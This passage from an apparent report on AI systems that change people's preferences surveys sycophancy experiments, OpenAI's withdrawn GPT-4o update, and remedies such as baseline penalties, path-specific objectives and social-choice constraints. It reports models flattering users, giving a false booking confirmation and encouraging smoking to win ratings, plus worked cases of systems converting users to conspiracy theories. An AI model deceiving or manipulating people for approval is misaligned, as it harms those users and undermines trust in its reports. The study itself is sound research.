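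The simulated users are the main weakness. The researchers asked a language model to write hints of gullibility into the users' descriptions, and real people's vulnerabilities may be harder to detect. Williams and colleagues accept that their simulated feedback isn't typical of real users in every situation, but argue that it only has to resemble feedback from a small minority. They describe the third situation, where harmful choices always turn out to be enjoyable, as unrealistic.

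The experiments are also better evidence about gaining approval than about changing preferences. The tempted users and the political users already held the wishes and views that the model endorsed, and each conversation contained only one reply from the model. The false booking confirmation changed what the user believed, and she would presumably have rated it badly if she had known the truth. The smoking advice comes closest to the influence that the two-reward theorem describes, because the model affected what the user did in order to get better ratings later. Even there, the researchers measured the user's action and her ratings, and she could have tried smoking without valuing it any differently.

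### The GPT-4o update

A similar problem occurred in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind it. The company began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

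Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, its automated evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

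This case shows that a problem like the one in the simulations can reach real users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no experiment that separated their effects. Like Alice's satisfaction with her assistant, the favourable user trial was weak evidence that the model served people well, because training had rewarded the model for winning approval. OpenAI's account describes the model's behaviour and doesn't establish that anyone's preferences changed.

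### A trial with people

Testing whether chatbots change what people want requires experiments that last longer than a conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT through text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

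People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. Random assignment supports only the comparisons between versions of the chatbot. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial has no equivalent of the inaction policy and doesn't show how the same people would have changed without a chatbot.

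Of the four outcomes, emotional dependence is the closest to a preference, since a dependent person presumably wants to use the chatbot more. But someone may rely on a chatbot because her friends have moved away and still prefer an evening with them. A trial of preferences would offer people a choice, such as an hour with a friend or an hour with the chatbot, before and after the four weeks. It would randomly assign some of them to go without a chatbot, and repeat the choice a few weeks after the others had stopped using it. If only the chatbot users chose the chatbot more often than before, and still did so after the break, that would be fairly good evidence that their preferences had changed. The researchers would still need to ask why, because some users might simply have learned that the chatbot was better company than they had expected.

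## Limiting how far a system shifts preferences

A developer who finds that training rewards a system for changing people can alter the training in several ways, each with its own cost.

| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Penalise shifts away from a baseline | Less engagement, and someone has to choose the baseline |
| Ignore reward gained by changing the person | Changes can still happen as side effects |
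| Reward the system for keeping preferences the same | The person may miss changes she would have welcomed |
| Set limits on how a system may change people | Someone has to choose every limit |

### Penalising departures from a baseline

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating how a recommender would change its users before anyone deploys it. Their method has three steps:

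1. Train a neural network on records of what a site showed people and what they chose. The network estimates each person's next preferences, and a Boltzmann-type formula turns these into predicted choices. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.
2. Give the network one person's history and let the new recommender produce a list of items. Simulate the person's choice, add it to the history and repeat.
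3. Do this many times to find out how preferences would probably develop.

The developer then needs a standard for judging the shifts. Carroll and colleagues named two ways preferences could develop that they somewhat trusted, and treated any large departure from these as suspect, without trying to define bad shifts. In one, users keep their initial preferences, $u_0$. In the other, users develop the preferences $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ they would have had if the site had shown them random items.

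Let $r_t(u)$ be the value of the item chosen at step $t$ according to preferences $u$, and let $u_t^{\pi}$ be the preferences that the recommender actually produces. A departure from the initial preferences costs $r_t(u_t^{\pi}) - r_t(u_0)$, so a recommender loses reward if people like its items only because it has changed them. Subtracting both departures, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, gives

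$$(1 - \lambda_1 - \lambda_2)\, r_t(u_t^{\pi}) + \lambda_1 r_t(u_0) + \lambda_2 r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})$$

The penalty therefore works like a vote among three versions of the user. In the experiments, each version had equal weight.

These experiments used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users in some parts of the circle chose more predictably and were easier to engage, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' preferences toward those parts. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained directly on these users.

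| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the highest engagement, but its items were worthless according to users' initial preferences. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight, though a company might disagree. The rise in the last column, from 6.33 to 16.05, is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalised recommender was optimised to maximise that sum. It does show that a recommender can learn to stay close to both baselines and still engage people.

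Developers of a real site can't observe users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with the learned model in place of the simulated users. The model correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised recommender's value by the random-item preferences, giving 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83. A developer could use such a model to compare two recommenders, but using it to certify one as harmless would be risky.

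The researchers chose a setting in which a recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences, and they acknowledge that real users probably change in more complicated ways. Later criticism has mostly concerned the baseline. Valuing items by the preferences users would have if shown random items is a form of natural shifts reward, and the DR-MDP comparison showed that optimizing such a reward can still turn Derek into an unhappy poet.

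### Ignoring reward gained through the person

Penalizing preference shifts requires deciding how large the penalty for each shift should be. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid this decision by removing the system's incentive to cause the shift. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action can easily harm it. Political beliefs are one example, since few people would trust a company to write down which beliefs its users should have.

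A path-specific objective values an action $a$ as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action $\bar{a}$:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})$$

Here $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar{a}}$ is the course the delicate part would take after the default action. The chosen action's other effects count as usual.

In the earlier example of Alice's assistant, encouragement earned 5 on each of ten evenings, while a soothing talk earned 0 on the first and 8 on each of the others. Suppose Alice's attitude to her health is delicate and encouragement is the default. The assistant now has to value the nine later evenings at 5 each, as if the talk had not changed her attitude. The talk is worth 45 in total and encouragement 50, so the assistant has no reason to give the talk.

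Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects 10. If his position is designated as delicate, the agent has to value its plan as if he were still on the path, which makes the short way worth nothing, so it takes the long way. However, if he falls into the river by accident, the agent takes his new position into account and uses the short way.

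The researchers count this as an advantage because the agent adapts to events it did not deliberately cause. The advantage is more doubtful for preferences. If a faulty update makes readers fond of clickbait, a recommender that takes their current preferences as its new starting point will keep serving it.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention precisely and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome passes the path test for control described earlier. A path-specific objective removes the path through preferences, so any remaining change in preferences is an unintended side effect.

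This is enough only if unintended changes are mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested their objective on a simulated news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but they still drifted. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift. Accurate recommendations increased the drift because they showed people the same topic more often. Farquhar and colleagues say that a single example can disprove stability but that proving it would be hard.

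The calculation also needs an estimate of what would have happened after the default action. Developers generally can't get this estimate from experiments alone when it covers more than one step, so they need a simulator or further assumptions about how people change.

### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, make unchanged preferences the goal. They represent a person's tastes and each item as arrows of length 1. How much she likes an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for the opposite. An item she likes turns her arrow towards it, and an item she dislikes turns her arrow away:

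$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\, q_t$$

Here $p_t$ is her taste arrow, $q_t$ the item and $\eta$ her sensitivity. After each update, the model rescales her arrow to length 1.

Suppose $\eta = 1$ and a site keeps recommending an item 30° from a user's tastes. The angle falls to about 16°, 8° and 4° after one, two and three recommendations, and her rating rises from 0.87 to nearly 1. High ratings are very easy to get in this model, because the site can pick anything she mildly likes and repeat it. If every user gets the nearest item in a limited catalogue, people with slightly different tastes end up with the same tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

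One proposal is to reward the system with $p_t \cdot p_0$, which is highest when a user's current tastes, $p_t$, match her initial tastes, $p_0$. Always recommending the item closest to her tastes fails by this standard, because her tastes move all the way to that item. Choosing at random between items can do better. If two items lie 30° to either side of her tastes and the system recommends each half the time, their pulls on her tastes balance on average.

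The items can't be too far apart, however. To find where a mixture takes her, Dean and Morgenstern add up the matrices $q_i q_i^{\top}$, weighted by how often the site shows each item. Her tastes move towards the sum's dominant eigenvector, the direction along which the items line up most strongly. With items 30° on either side of her initial tastes, the strength is 0.75 along those tastes and 0.25 across them, so she stays near where she began. With items at 60°, the two figures swap, so she soon leans towards one item, starts to dislike the other, and moves further from her initial tastes each time she sees either.

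With suitable items, the total shortfall from perfect stationarity provably grows only logarithmically with the number of recommendations. The proof assumes that each recommendation affects the user less than the one before. If her sensitivity stays constant, her tastes keep changing. The site also has to learn her initial tastes by showing her items, and each item shifts those tastes slightly.

Stationarity reduces enjoyment somewhat, since the mixture gets ratings of about 0.87 while a single repeated item would approach 1. A larger problem doesn't appear in the model, because only recommendations change people there. Real people also change because of friends, books and age, and a system with this reward would gain from undoing those changes, which is lock-in again. For this reason, Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, even though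 initial preferences are one of their two baselines. A path-specific objective doesn't create this incentive, because the system gets no reward for holding preferences in place.

### Moving goals and irreversible actions

A system can also leave preferences alone and prepare for them to change. In an *assistance game*, such as cooperative IRL, a robot helps a person whose goal it doesn't fully know. If the goal can change, the robot has an extra reason to avoid actions it can't undo.

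Suppose a family no longer plays its piano. Giving it away is worth 10 if they never want it again and −40 if they do. Storing it is worth 7 either way. If $p$ is the chance that they change their minds, giving it away is worth $10 - 50p$ on average, so storage is better once $p$ exceeds 6%. A robot that assumes fixed preferences sets $p$ to 0 and gives the piano away.

In *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, Mayer (2024) simulated small games in which a robot could permanently close routes between positions. When the simulated person acted randomly or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, although one might expect it to become more cautious. The robot rarely took such actions when the person acted optimally.

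One possible reason is that closing a route prevents a clumsy person from taking it by mistake, though this doesn't explain why a faster-moving goal would make closing routes more attractive. The games had only two or four positions, so they provide little evidence about household robots. But they show that telling a system that goals change doesn't automatically make it cautious. A developer who wants caution may have to add a separate penalty for irreversible actions.

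### Limits stated as meta-preferences

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and often good, so they try to restrict how it happens. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (the lasting commitments that make up a person's idea of who she is) and abstract values. A person's craving for a burger and her wish to be healthy can then both be real preferences.

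The model also separates two sources of influence. The system chooses an action $a_t$, such as which video to recommend. Designers and institutions choose the interaction structure $m_t$, such as whether the next video starts by itself. The world $x$, the preferences $\theta$ and the person's beliefs $b$ then change together:

$$(x_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x_t, \theta_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)$$

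This separation helps assign responsibility. If people watch until 3 a.m. only when autoplay is on, retraining the recommender may not help. The two parts are harder to separate in a chatbot, whose choice of words is both its action and how it frames the options. Kanwal and Tran expect future algorithms to plan both parts together.

The system may use only policies that respect five meta-preferences. Two of them, inner coherence and reflective endorsement, are

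$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}, \qquad D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

In the first, $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how much the layers differ on what to do in the current situation $s_t$ (the world and the person's beliefs about it). In the second, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied she is with the whole course of events $\tau$, judged by her final preferences $\theta_T$. Each $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance.

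To illustrate inner coherence, suppose that Alice would order a burger on 90% of evenings if she followed her cravings and on 10% if she followed her values. If the disagreement is the gap between these, 0.8, it adds up to 8 over ten evenings without discounting. An assistant could help her enjoy vegetables, so that following her cravings would mean a burger on only 40% of evenings, and the total would fall to 3. Or it could persuade her to stop caring about her health, which could bring the total to 0. The second method scores better under the formula, although Kanwal and Tran's own example revises the lower layer to fit the higher one.

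The formula also counts disagreement that the system did not cause. If the tolerance were 5 and Alice had been this conflicted for years, even an assistant that did nothing would exceed the limit.

The remaining three limits work as follows:

- *Bounded influence* compares the person's expected preferences with those under a baseline policy. It limits the distance between them at each step to $\delta_{\max}$ and the sum of the distances to a budget $B$.
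- *Epistemic integrity* requires that, on average, the person's factual errors do not grow from one step to the next, for any belief that affects her preferences. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* asks the system to preserve the person's options when it is unsure what she wants. Unlike the others, it comes without a formula for the limit.

Bounded influence can miss large shifts in preferences because it compares averages. Suppose a political moderate is at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a recommender will move her to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Her expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. Constrained real-time reward would not allow this, because it compares the probability of every sequence of preferences. The limit $\delta_{\max}$ is also meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps only the distance from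 the baseline, so a system could shift preferences by the full amount in one step.

### Whether the limits would protect Bob and Derek

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because the system can shape the preferences that the person uses to judge the outcome. Let the dissatisfaction $D_{\text{refl}}$ be the most that the person could have gained, by her final preferences, from a different course of events. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories for three steps, the influenced Bob values the result at 300. If the system leaves him alone, the natural Bob values the result at 30. Each value is the highest he could have had by his final preferences in that case, so $D_{\text{refl}} = 0$ for both policies and both pass.

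The limit works better for Derek, up to a point. If the assistant encourages him for three months, he ends as a poet who values the period at −20 and would have preferred 0, so his dissatisfaction is 20. But if the assistant stops in the third month, as it would under final reward, he is ambitious again at the end and his dissatisfaction is 0. Kanwal and Tran note that the person's verdict depends on when they are asked, and mention asking over a period of time instead. That would detect Derek's misery in between, but a converted Bob would approve every time.

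Requiring epistemic integrity would protect Bob, since the conspiracy theories make his beliefs less accurate, but only if someone can judge which theories are false. The requirement doesn't help if a system changes people's tastes or moral views without introducing factual errors. It could also forbid some ordinary teaching, such as a chemistry teacher first telling pupils that electrons circle the nucleus like planets and correcting this in later lessons.

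How strictly influence is limited therefore depends on the tolerances. With $B = 0$, expected preferences have to follow the baseline exactly, which nearly reproduces constrained real-time reward. With a very large $B$, only $\delta_{\max}$ limits influence. *Constructive Alignment* does not specify the tolerances, the baseline or how to measure each quantity, and it reports no experiment that might suggest suitable values. But it does suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows.

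Kanwal and Tran call the limits meta-preferences, but they choose the same five for everyone. Some people want to change quickly, and a limit that overrides this wish preserves a preference they want to lose. For example, Diana might ask her trainer to get her off the couch by any honest means, and someone who has decided to quit smoking may want the largest shift the system can produce.

### What makes a change legitimate

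The remedies so far mostly limit the size of a change or the reward from it. Philosophers have paid more attention to how a change comes about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences *adaptive*, meaning that they adjust to what is available without the person intending or noticing it. He contrasts them with preferences that someone deliberately cultivates, as when a person who can't afford to travel decides to take an interest in local history.

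Mode collapse in Dean and Morgenstern's model looks much like adaptive preference. People come to love the nearest item in the catalogue because the site shows them nothing closer to what they first wanted. Their high final ratings are therefore poor evidence that the catalogue serves them well.

Elster's point is also a problem for remedies that protect initial preferences. Suppose a woman tells a job site that she isn't interested in engineering, and the reason is that no firm in her town would ever have hired her. A site that keeps her preferences stationary will never show her an engineering job. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. The site could show her some engineering jobs and see whether she still declines, but this is an attempt to influence her, which a strict limit on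 influence might forbid.

Nora Ammann, who writes on value change and AI, distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes of values. On her account, one plausible mark of a legitimate change is that the person directed it herself. This is a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently even though their numbers are the same. If Diana asked for the nudges, knows their purpose and can turn them off, she directs the change. Bob, we assume, never learned that the system was choosing what he saw in order to convert him. Laws against manipulation similarly restrict how people may be influenced, whatever preferences result.

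A test that judges a preference change by the process behind it can still give uncomfortable answers. It permits the change when someone reasons her way freely into a conspiracy theory, but rules out a well-meant deception that frees someone from an addiction. Anyone who cares only about how people's lives turn out will think both answers are wrong. A defender of the test can reply that a company is poorly placed to judge how people's lives should turn out, but can fairly easily avoid deceiving them.

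Preference changes can also be more or less self-directed. Few people choose their first language or their taste in food, yet people generally consider those preferences legitimate. A designer would have to decide how much the person must know about a change, whether she must agree to it beforehand, and how easily she must be able to reverse it.

### Inaction for a system already in use

Most of these remedies compare the system with a baseline, which is hardest to define for a product that people have used for years. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender with what would happen if users could see and consider all the available content. Since no user can do that, they use random recommendations instead. But in their simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' tastes, roughly in the opposite direction from the recommenders.

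Developers could use the previous version of the product as the baseline, which is easy to measure, but small changes add up. If each version is allowed to move users 0.05 along a political scale compared with the last, twenty versions could move them by 1 without any version exceeding the limit.

Using today's preferences as the starting point has a similar flaw, because the system has already helped form them and could now lock them in.

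A third possibility is to take the product away from some people at random. *Constructive Alignment* cites a study that did this with Facebook before the 2018 elections in the United States. People who lost access consumed less news, became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. This is much better evidence than a simulation, but it shows what happens when people stop using a product, which may differ from how they would have developed without it. People who leave Facebook also still have friends who use it, read newspapers that compete with it and vote for politicians who campaign on it. An experiment could show how their preferences would have developed if Facebook had never existed only by removing it from their whole society.

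## Learning the changing values of a society

A system that serves a whole society has many reward functions instead of one. People disagree, so a policy that suits most of them may suit some very badly. A town's average opinion can also shift as people move in and out, even if nobody changes their mind. Values spread from person to person too, so a recommender that persuades one reader may indirectly persuade her friends. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective decision-making with local social influence* (2026) models this spread among people who choose between two options under the influence of their neighbours. The network that connects them switches among several layouts, so a person's neighbours can change over time.

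Social choice theory offers voting rules and other ways for a group to decide. But as *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) points out, it generally assumes that preferences stay the same and that earlier decisions don't shape them. The paper argues for combining social choice theory with the theory of MDPs, which already describes how one decision affects the next.

### Shared meanings, different priorities

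Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a society's values with a reward vector and several sets of weights. Everyone shares the reward vector. It has one component for each value, such as safety or comfort, which measures how far an action promotes that value. The weights differ between clusters of people with different priorities. With $m$ values, the reward function of cluster $l$ is

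$$R_l(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{l,i}\, R_i(s, a)$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for value $i$, and each cluster's weights $w_{l,i}$ add up to 1. The model assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means in practice and differ mainly in how much they care about each one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field with such agreement.

One of their test problems involves firefighters who care about professionalism (following best practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). The numbers below are invented. The last three columns give each plan's total value to firefighters who give professionalism a weight of 0.8, 0.7 or 0.3.

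| Plan | Professionalism | Proximity | Weight 0.8 | Weight 0.7 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for backup | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Go in at once | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

All three firefighters can accept the first two columns and still disagree about what to do. The two with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 would both wait for backup, so putting them in separate clusters may add little.

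The researchers use three measures to decide how many clusters a society needs. Each depends on *discordance*, the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently.

- *Coherence* is 1 minus the average discordance between the learned ranking for a value and each person's own ranking for that value. It is high if the learned meaning of "safety" matches what people mean by it.
- *Representativeness* makes the same comparison for overall preferences. It is high if each person's cluster ranks trajectories as she does.
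- *Conciseness* is the discordance between the two most similar clusters. It is low if two clusters want almost the same thing.

The method aims first for the highest coherence. Given that, it looks for the clusters and weights that minimise

$$\frac{1 - \text{representativeness}}{1 + \text{conciseness}}$$

This formula gives much more weight to representing people well than to keeping the clusters distinct. Raising representativeness from 0.92 to 0.97 cuts the score by more than 60%, while raising conciseness from 0.05 to 0.16 cuts it by about 10%.

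The algorithm, called SVSL-P, works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons from everyone. Each person says which of two trajectories is better by each value separately, and which she prefers overall. Fit a first version of the reward vector and the clusters to these answers.
2. Act in the environment with a policy that takes a cluster's weights as an input, and record what happens.
3. At regular intervals, ask a random group of people to compare pairs of the recorded trajectories.
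4. Assign each person to the cluster that best predicts her answers. Then adjust the reward vector and the weights to make the answers more probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. Train the policy on the new rewards and return to step 2.

The later questions matter because a reward vector can fit the first comparisons well and still give poor guidance in situations those comparisons didn't cover. Asking about each value separately also distinguishes disagreements about what a value means from disagreements about its priority. The method produces one policy per cluster, whereas the companion paper *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) infers the weights of individual agents.

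### Results in two simulated societies

The firefighter problem has 400 states and 5 actions. Its society consists of 15 simulated firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. In the other problem, a car drives across a grid of roads. Its 28 simulated users, two for each of 14 sets of weights, care about achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps).

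Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared SVSL-P with two other methods over ten runs. SVSL, their earlier clustering method, uses only the first set of questions. PbMORL uses further questions but doesn't look for clusters, so the researchers assigned each agent to the best match among evenly spaced sets of weights. In the table, coherence is an average over the values, and utility loss is the largest loss for any set of weights when the agent uses the clusters' learned policies instead of the reference ones.

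| Problem | Method | Representativeness | Coherence | Conciseness | Utility loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 1.24 |
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 46.65 |
| Car | SVSL-P | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 1.52 |
| Car | PbMORL | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1.78 |
| Car | SVSL | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 18.56 |

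The further questions are worth asking because SVSL's clusters represented the firefighters about as well as PbMORL's did, but its policies were useless. SVSL-P did best on representativeness and coherence in both problems, though in the car problem its lead in representativeness was small and its coherence for comfort was only 0.75.

SVSL-P found four clusters of firefighters in eight runs and all five in the other two. In the car problem, it found between four and six clusters for 14 sets of weights. Finding fewer clusters than sets of weights may not be a mistake, since people with slightly different weights often want the same thing. But some pairs of clusters had different preferences and still led to the same policy. Among the firefighters, only 47% of the clusters' policies were optimal for some set of weights, although the rest came close.

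These results don't test the main assumption, because the researchers built both societies around one shared reward vector. Real people may mean quite different things by "safety". The method also needs a very large number of answers. With the settings listed for the firefighter problem, the algorithm queries 11 of the 15 firefighters on 400 occasions, about 300 pairs of trajectories each time, for an average of 88,000 pairs per firefighter. Each pair requires three judgments, so at five seconds a judgment, a real firefighter would spend more than 360 hours answering. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that the method will have to use fewer questions in real applications.

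### From one survey to the next

SVSL-P learns a society's values at a single point in time. The simulated agents' weights never change, and the algorithm treats all of an agent's answers as evidence about the same weights. A real firefighter could change her priorities during 360 hours of questions, and the method would then fit a compromise between her old and new priorities, as IRL does for a driver who becomes more cautious.

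One could repeat the procedure every year and compare the results. Suppose that after a fatal fire, more firefighters want to wait for backup. They may now care more about professionalism, which would change the weights. They may instead have kept the same priorities but come to believe that going in at once saves fewer lives, which would change the reward vector. Or the firefighters who always wanted to rush in may have left. The separate questions about each value would help to distinguish a change in the weights from a change in the reward vector. Following the same people from year to year would show how much of the shift came from departures.

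Repeated surveys still wouldn't show whether an AI system had caused the change. A randomised trial could, but if only half of the firefighters at a station used the system, it could also change the views of the other half through their conversations with colleagues. Comparing the two halves would then underestimate the system's influence, so randomising whole stations would be better.

### When decisions change the voters

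Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, model a group whose decisions change what its members want. Their running example is MoveOn, an online advocacy group with more than five million members, which must repeatedly choose a cause to campaign for. Campaigning for one cause changes members' opinions, so it should affect which cause the group chooses next.

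In the model, the state is the list of all members' rankings, and the action is the cause that the group chooses. Each member's ranking can then change, with probabilities that depend on her present ranking and the chosen cause. A policy selects a cause for every possible list of rankings, so it is also a voting rule, and one can ask whether it meets the usual standards for voting rules. The designer supplies a reward function, and the aim is to maximise the discounted total reward.

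A small invented example shows how the aim and the standards can conflict. A society of 100 people chooses between A and B in each round. Seventy people support A and gain 1 each when the society chooses it. The other thirty support B and gain 2 each from that. Every round of B converts ten A-supporters into B-supporters, while A changes nobody. (A fixed number of converts is simpler than the independent, random changes in the model of Parkes and Procaccia.)

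| Round | A, by current preferences | B, by current preferences | B, by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| 3 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 240 | 180 |

A planner who maximises current satisfaction over three rounds chooses B every time and converts thirty people. By people's initial preferences, this is 30 points worse than choosing A. The planner's objective is the same real-time reward that led a system to convert Bob, applied to a hundred people. As with Bob, the result depends on the horizon. A is better with one round, and the plans tie at 140 with two.

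The higher gain for B-supporters speeds up the conversion but isn't necessary for it. If they gained only 1 each, choosing B throughout would still overtake choosing A at the tenth round, with a total of 720 against 700. By then everyone supports B, so each round gives 100 points, whereas A never gives more than 70. A planner can therefore gain by making people's preferences more alike, even if no option is better than another. Klassen and colleagues warn of this incentive when they note that less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy.

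Condorcet consistency, a common standard for voting rules, would prevent the conversion. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and a Condorcet-consistent rule always chooses one if it exists. A has 70 supporters out of 100, so it is the Condorcet winner and the planner has to choose it. Choosing A converts nobody, so the planner has to choose it in every round. The society gives up 30 points of current satisfaction and keeps its present preferences.

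Parkes and Procaccia mention that a designer may want the group to reach consensus and could write this into the reward. This can backfire by rewarding the planner for eliminating disagreement. Suppose the planner earns a point only when it chooses everyone's favourite. Choosing A never earns anything, but choosing B every round earns a point from the eighth round on, because seven rounds are enough to convert all seventy A-supporters. Condorcet consistency would again rule out this plan.

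But Condorcet consistency protects whichever majority exists now. If the society started with 55 B-supporters, the same standard would require B in every round, and after five rounds nobody would support A. This would hold even if a previous planner had created that majority. To take the original preferences into account, a designer would have to store them in the state and decide how long they should count.

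Another difficulty is the number of states. A hundred members who each rank two options have $2^{100}$ possible lists of rankings, about $10^{30}$. If they all respond to decisions in the same way, only the number of members with each ranking matters, and 101 states are enough. With three options, counting this way reduces about $10^{78}$ states to about 97 million. Parkes and Procaccia use this reduction to prove that a computer can find the best policy that satisfies Condorcet consistency in time that grows only polynomially with the number of members. This result requires that the reward not depend on who holds which ranking, and that the numbers of options and types of member be fixed and small. They prove similar results for some other standards, such as the requirement that no member be a dictator.

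The model takes the probabilities of change as given, although estimating them is probably the hardest part in practice. Members respond to the group's decision but not to one another, so the model leaves out how values spread through a network. It also leaves open what to do when members arrive and depart.

If each round of B instead drives away ten A-supporters and attracts ten new B-supporters, the totals by current preferences are still 210 and 240, even though nobody changes her mind. A planner who counts only the satisfaction of current members therefore gains by replacing those who are hard to please. Preventing this requires deciding whether to count former members and people who might join.

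### Taking turns

A series of decisions can reflect different people's values at different times, even if no single decision satisfies everyone. Klassen and colleagues call this *temporal pluralism*. To score a series of decisions, they specify how and when to measure each person's situation and how to combine the measurements into one number.

In one example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it measures the share of dinners at which each friend has had her preferred food. The score is the product of all these shares, so it is zero if any of them is zero. With two friends and twenty dinners, alternating between their favourites gives each friend a share of 0.5 at both checks, for a score of $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. Ten dinners for one friend followed by ten for the other gives shares of 1 and 0 at the first check, so the score is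 zero. If the assistant checked only after the twentieth dinner, the two schedules would score the same.

Choosing when to check is therefore a moral decision as well as a technical one. Infrequent checks allow long periods of neglect, but a check after every decision may be impossible to pass, since the first dinner can't suit both friends. The assistant must also remember who has already had a turn, so its reward must depend on history.

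Taking turns doesn't preserve diversity if one of the options changes people, even though it looks fair. In the society of 100, suppose each option gets a share of every ten rounds equal to its share of support when those rounds begin. The first ten rounds contain seven of A and three of B, which leaves 40 A-supporters and 60 B-supporters. The next ten contain four of A and six of B, which is enough to convert the remaining A-supporters, so A has no supporters left within twenty rounds.

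Fixing the shares at their initial values doesn't help. B still converts everyone during the third set of ten rounds, and after that a society of B-supporters has to accept A 70% of the time. Klassen and colleagues raise a similar concern about the *Overton window*, the range of opinions a society considers acceptable. One proposal is that a language model should answer a question with all the views inside the window, but the window moves over time, and AI systems may help to move it.

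### Patient and impatient people

People also differ in how much they discount the future, and this makes it hard to combine their rewards even if those rewards never change. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with one person's wishes to work and to play, though the argument applies equally to two people who share a household robot. A day of play gives 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives these values:

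| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

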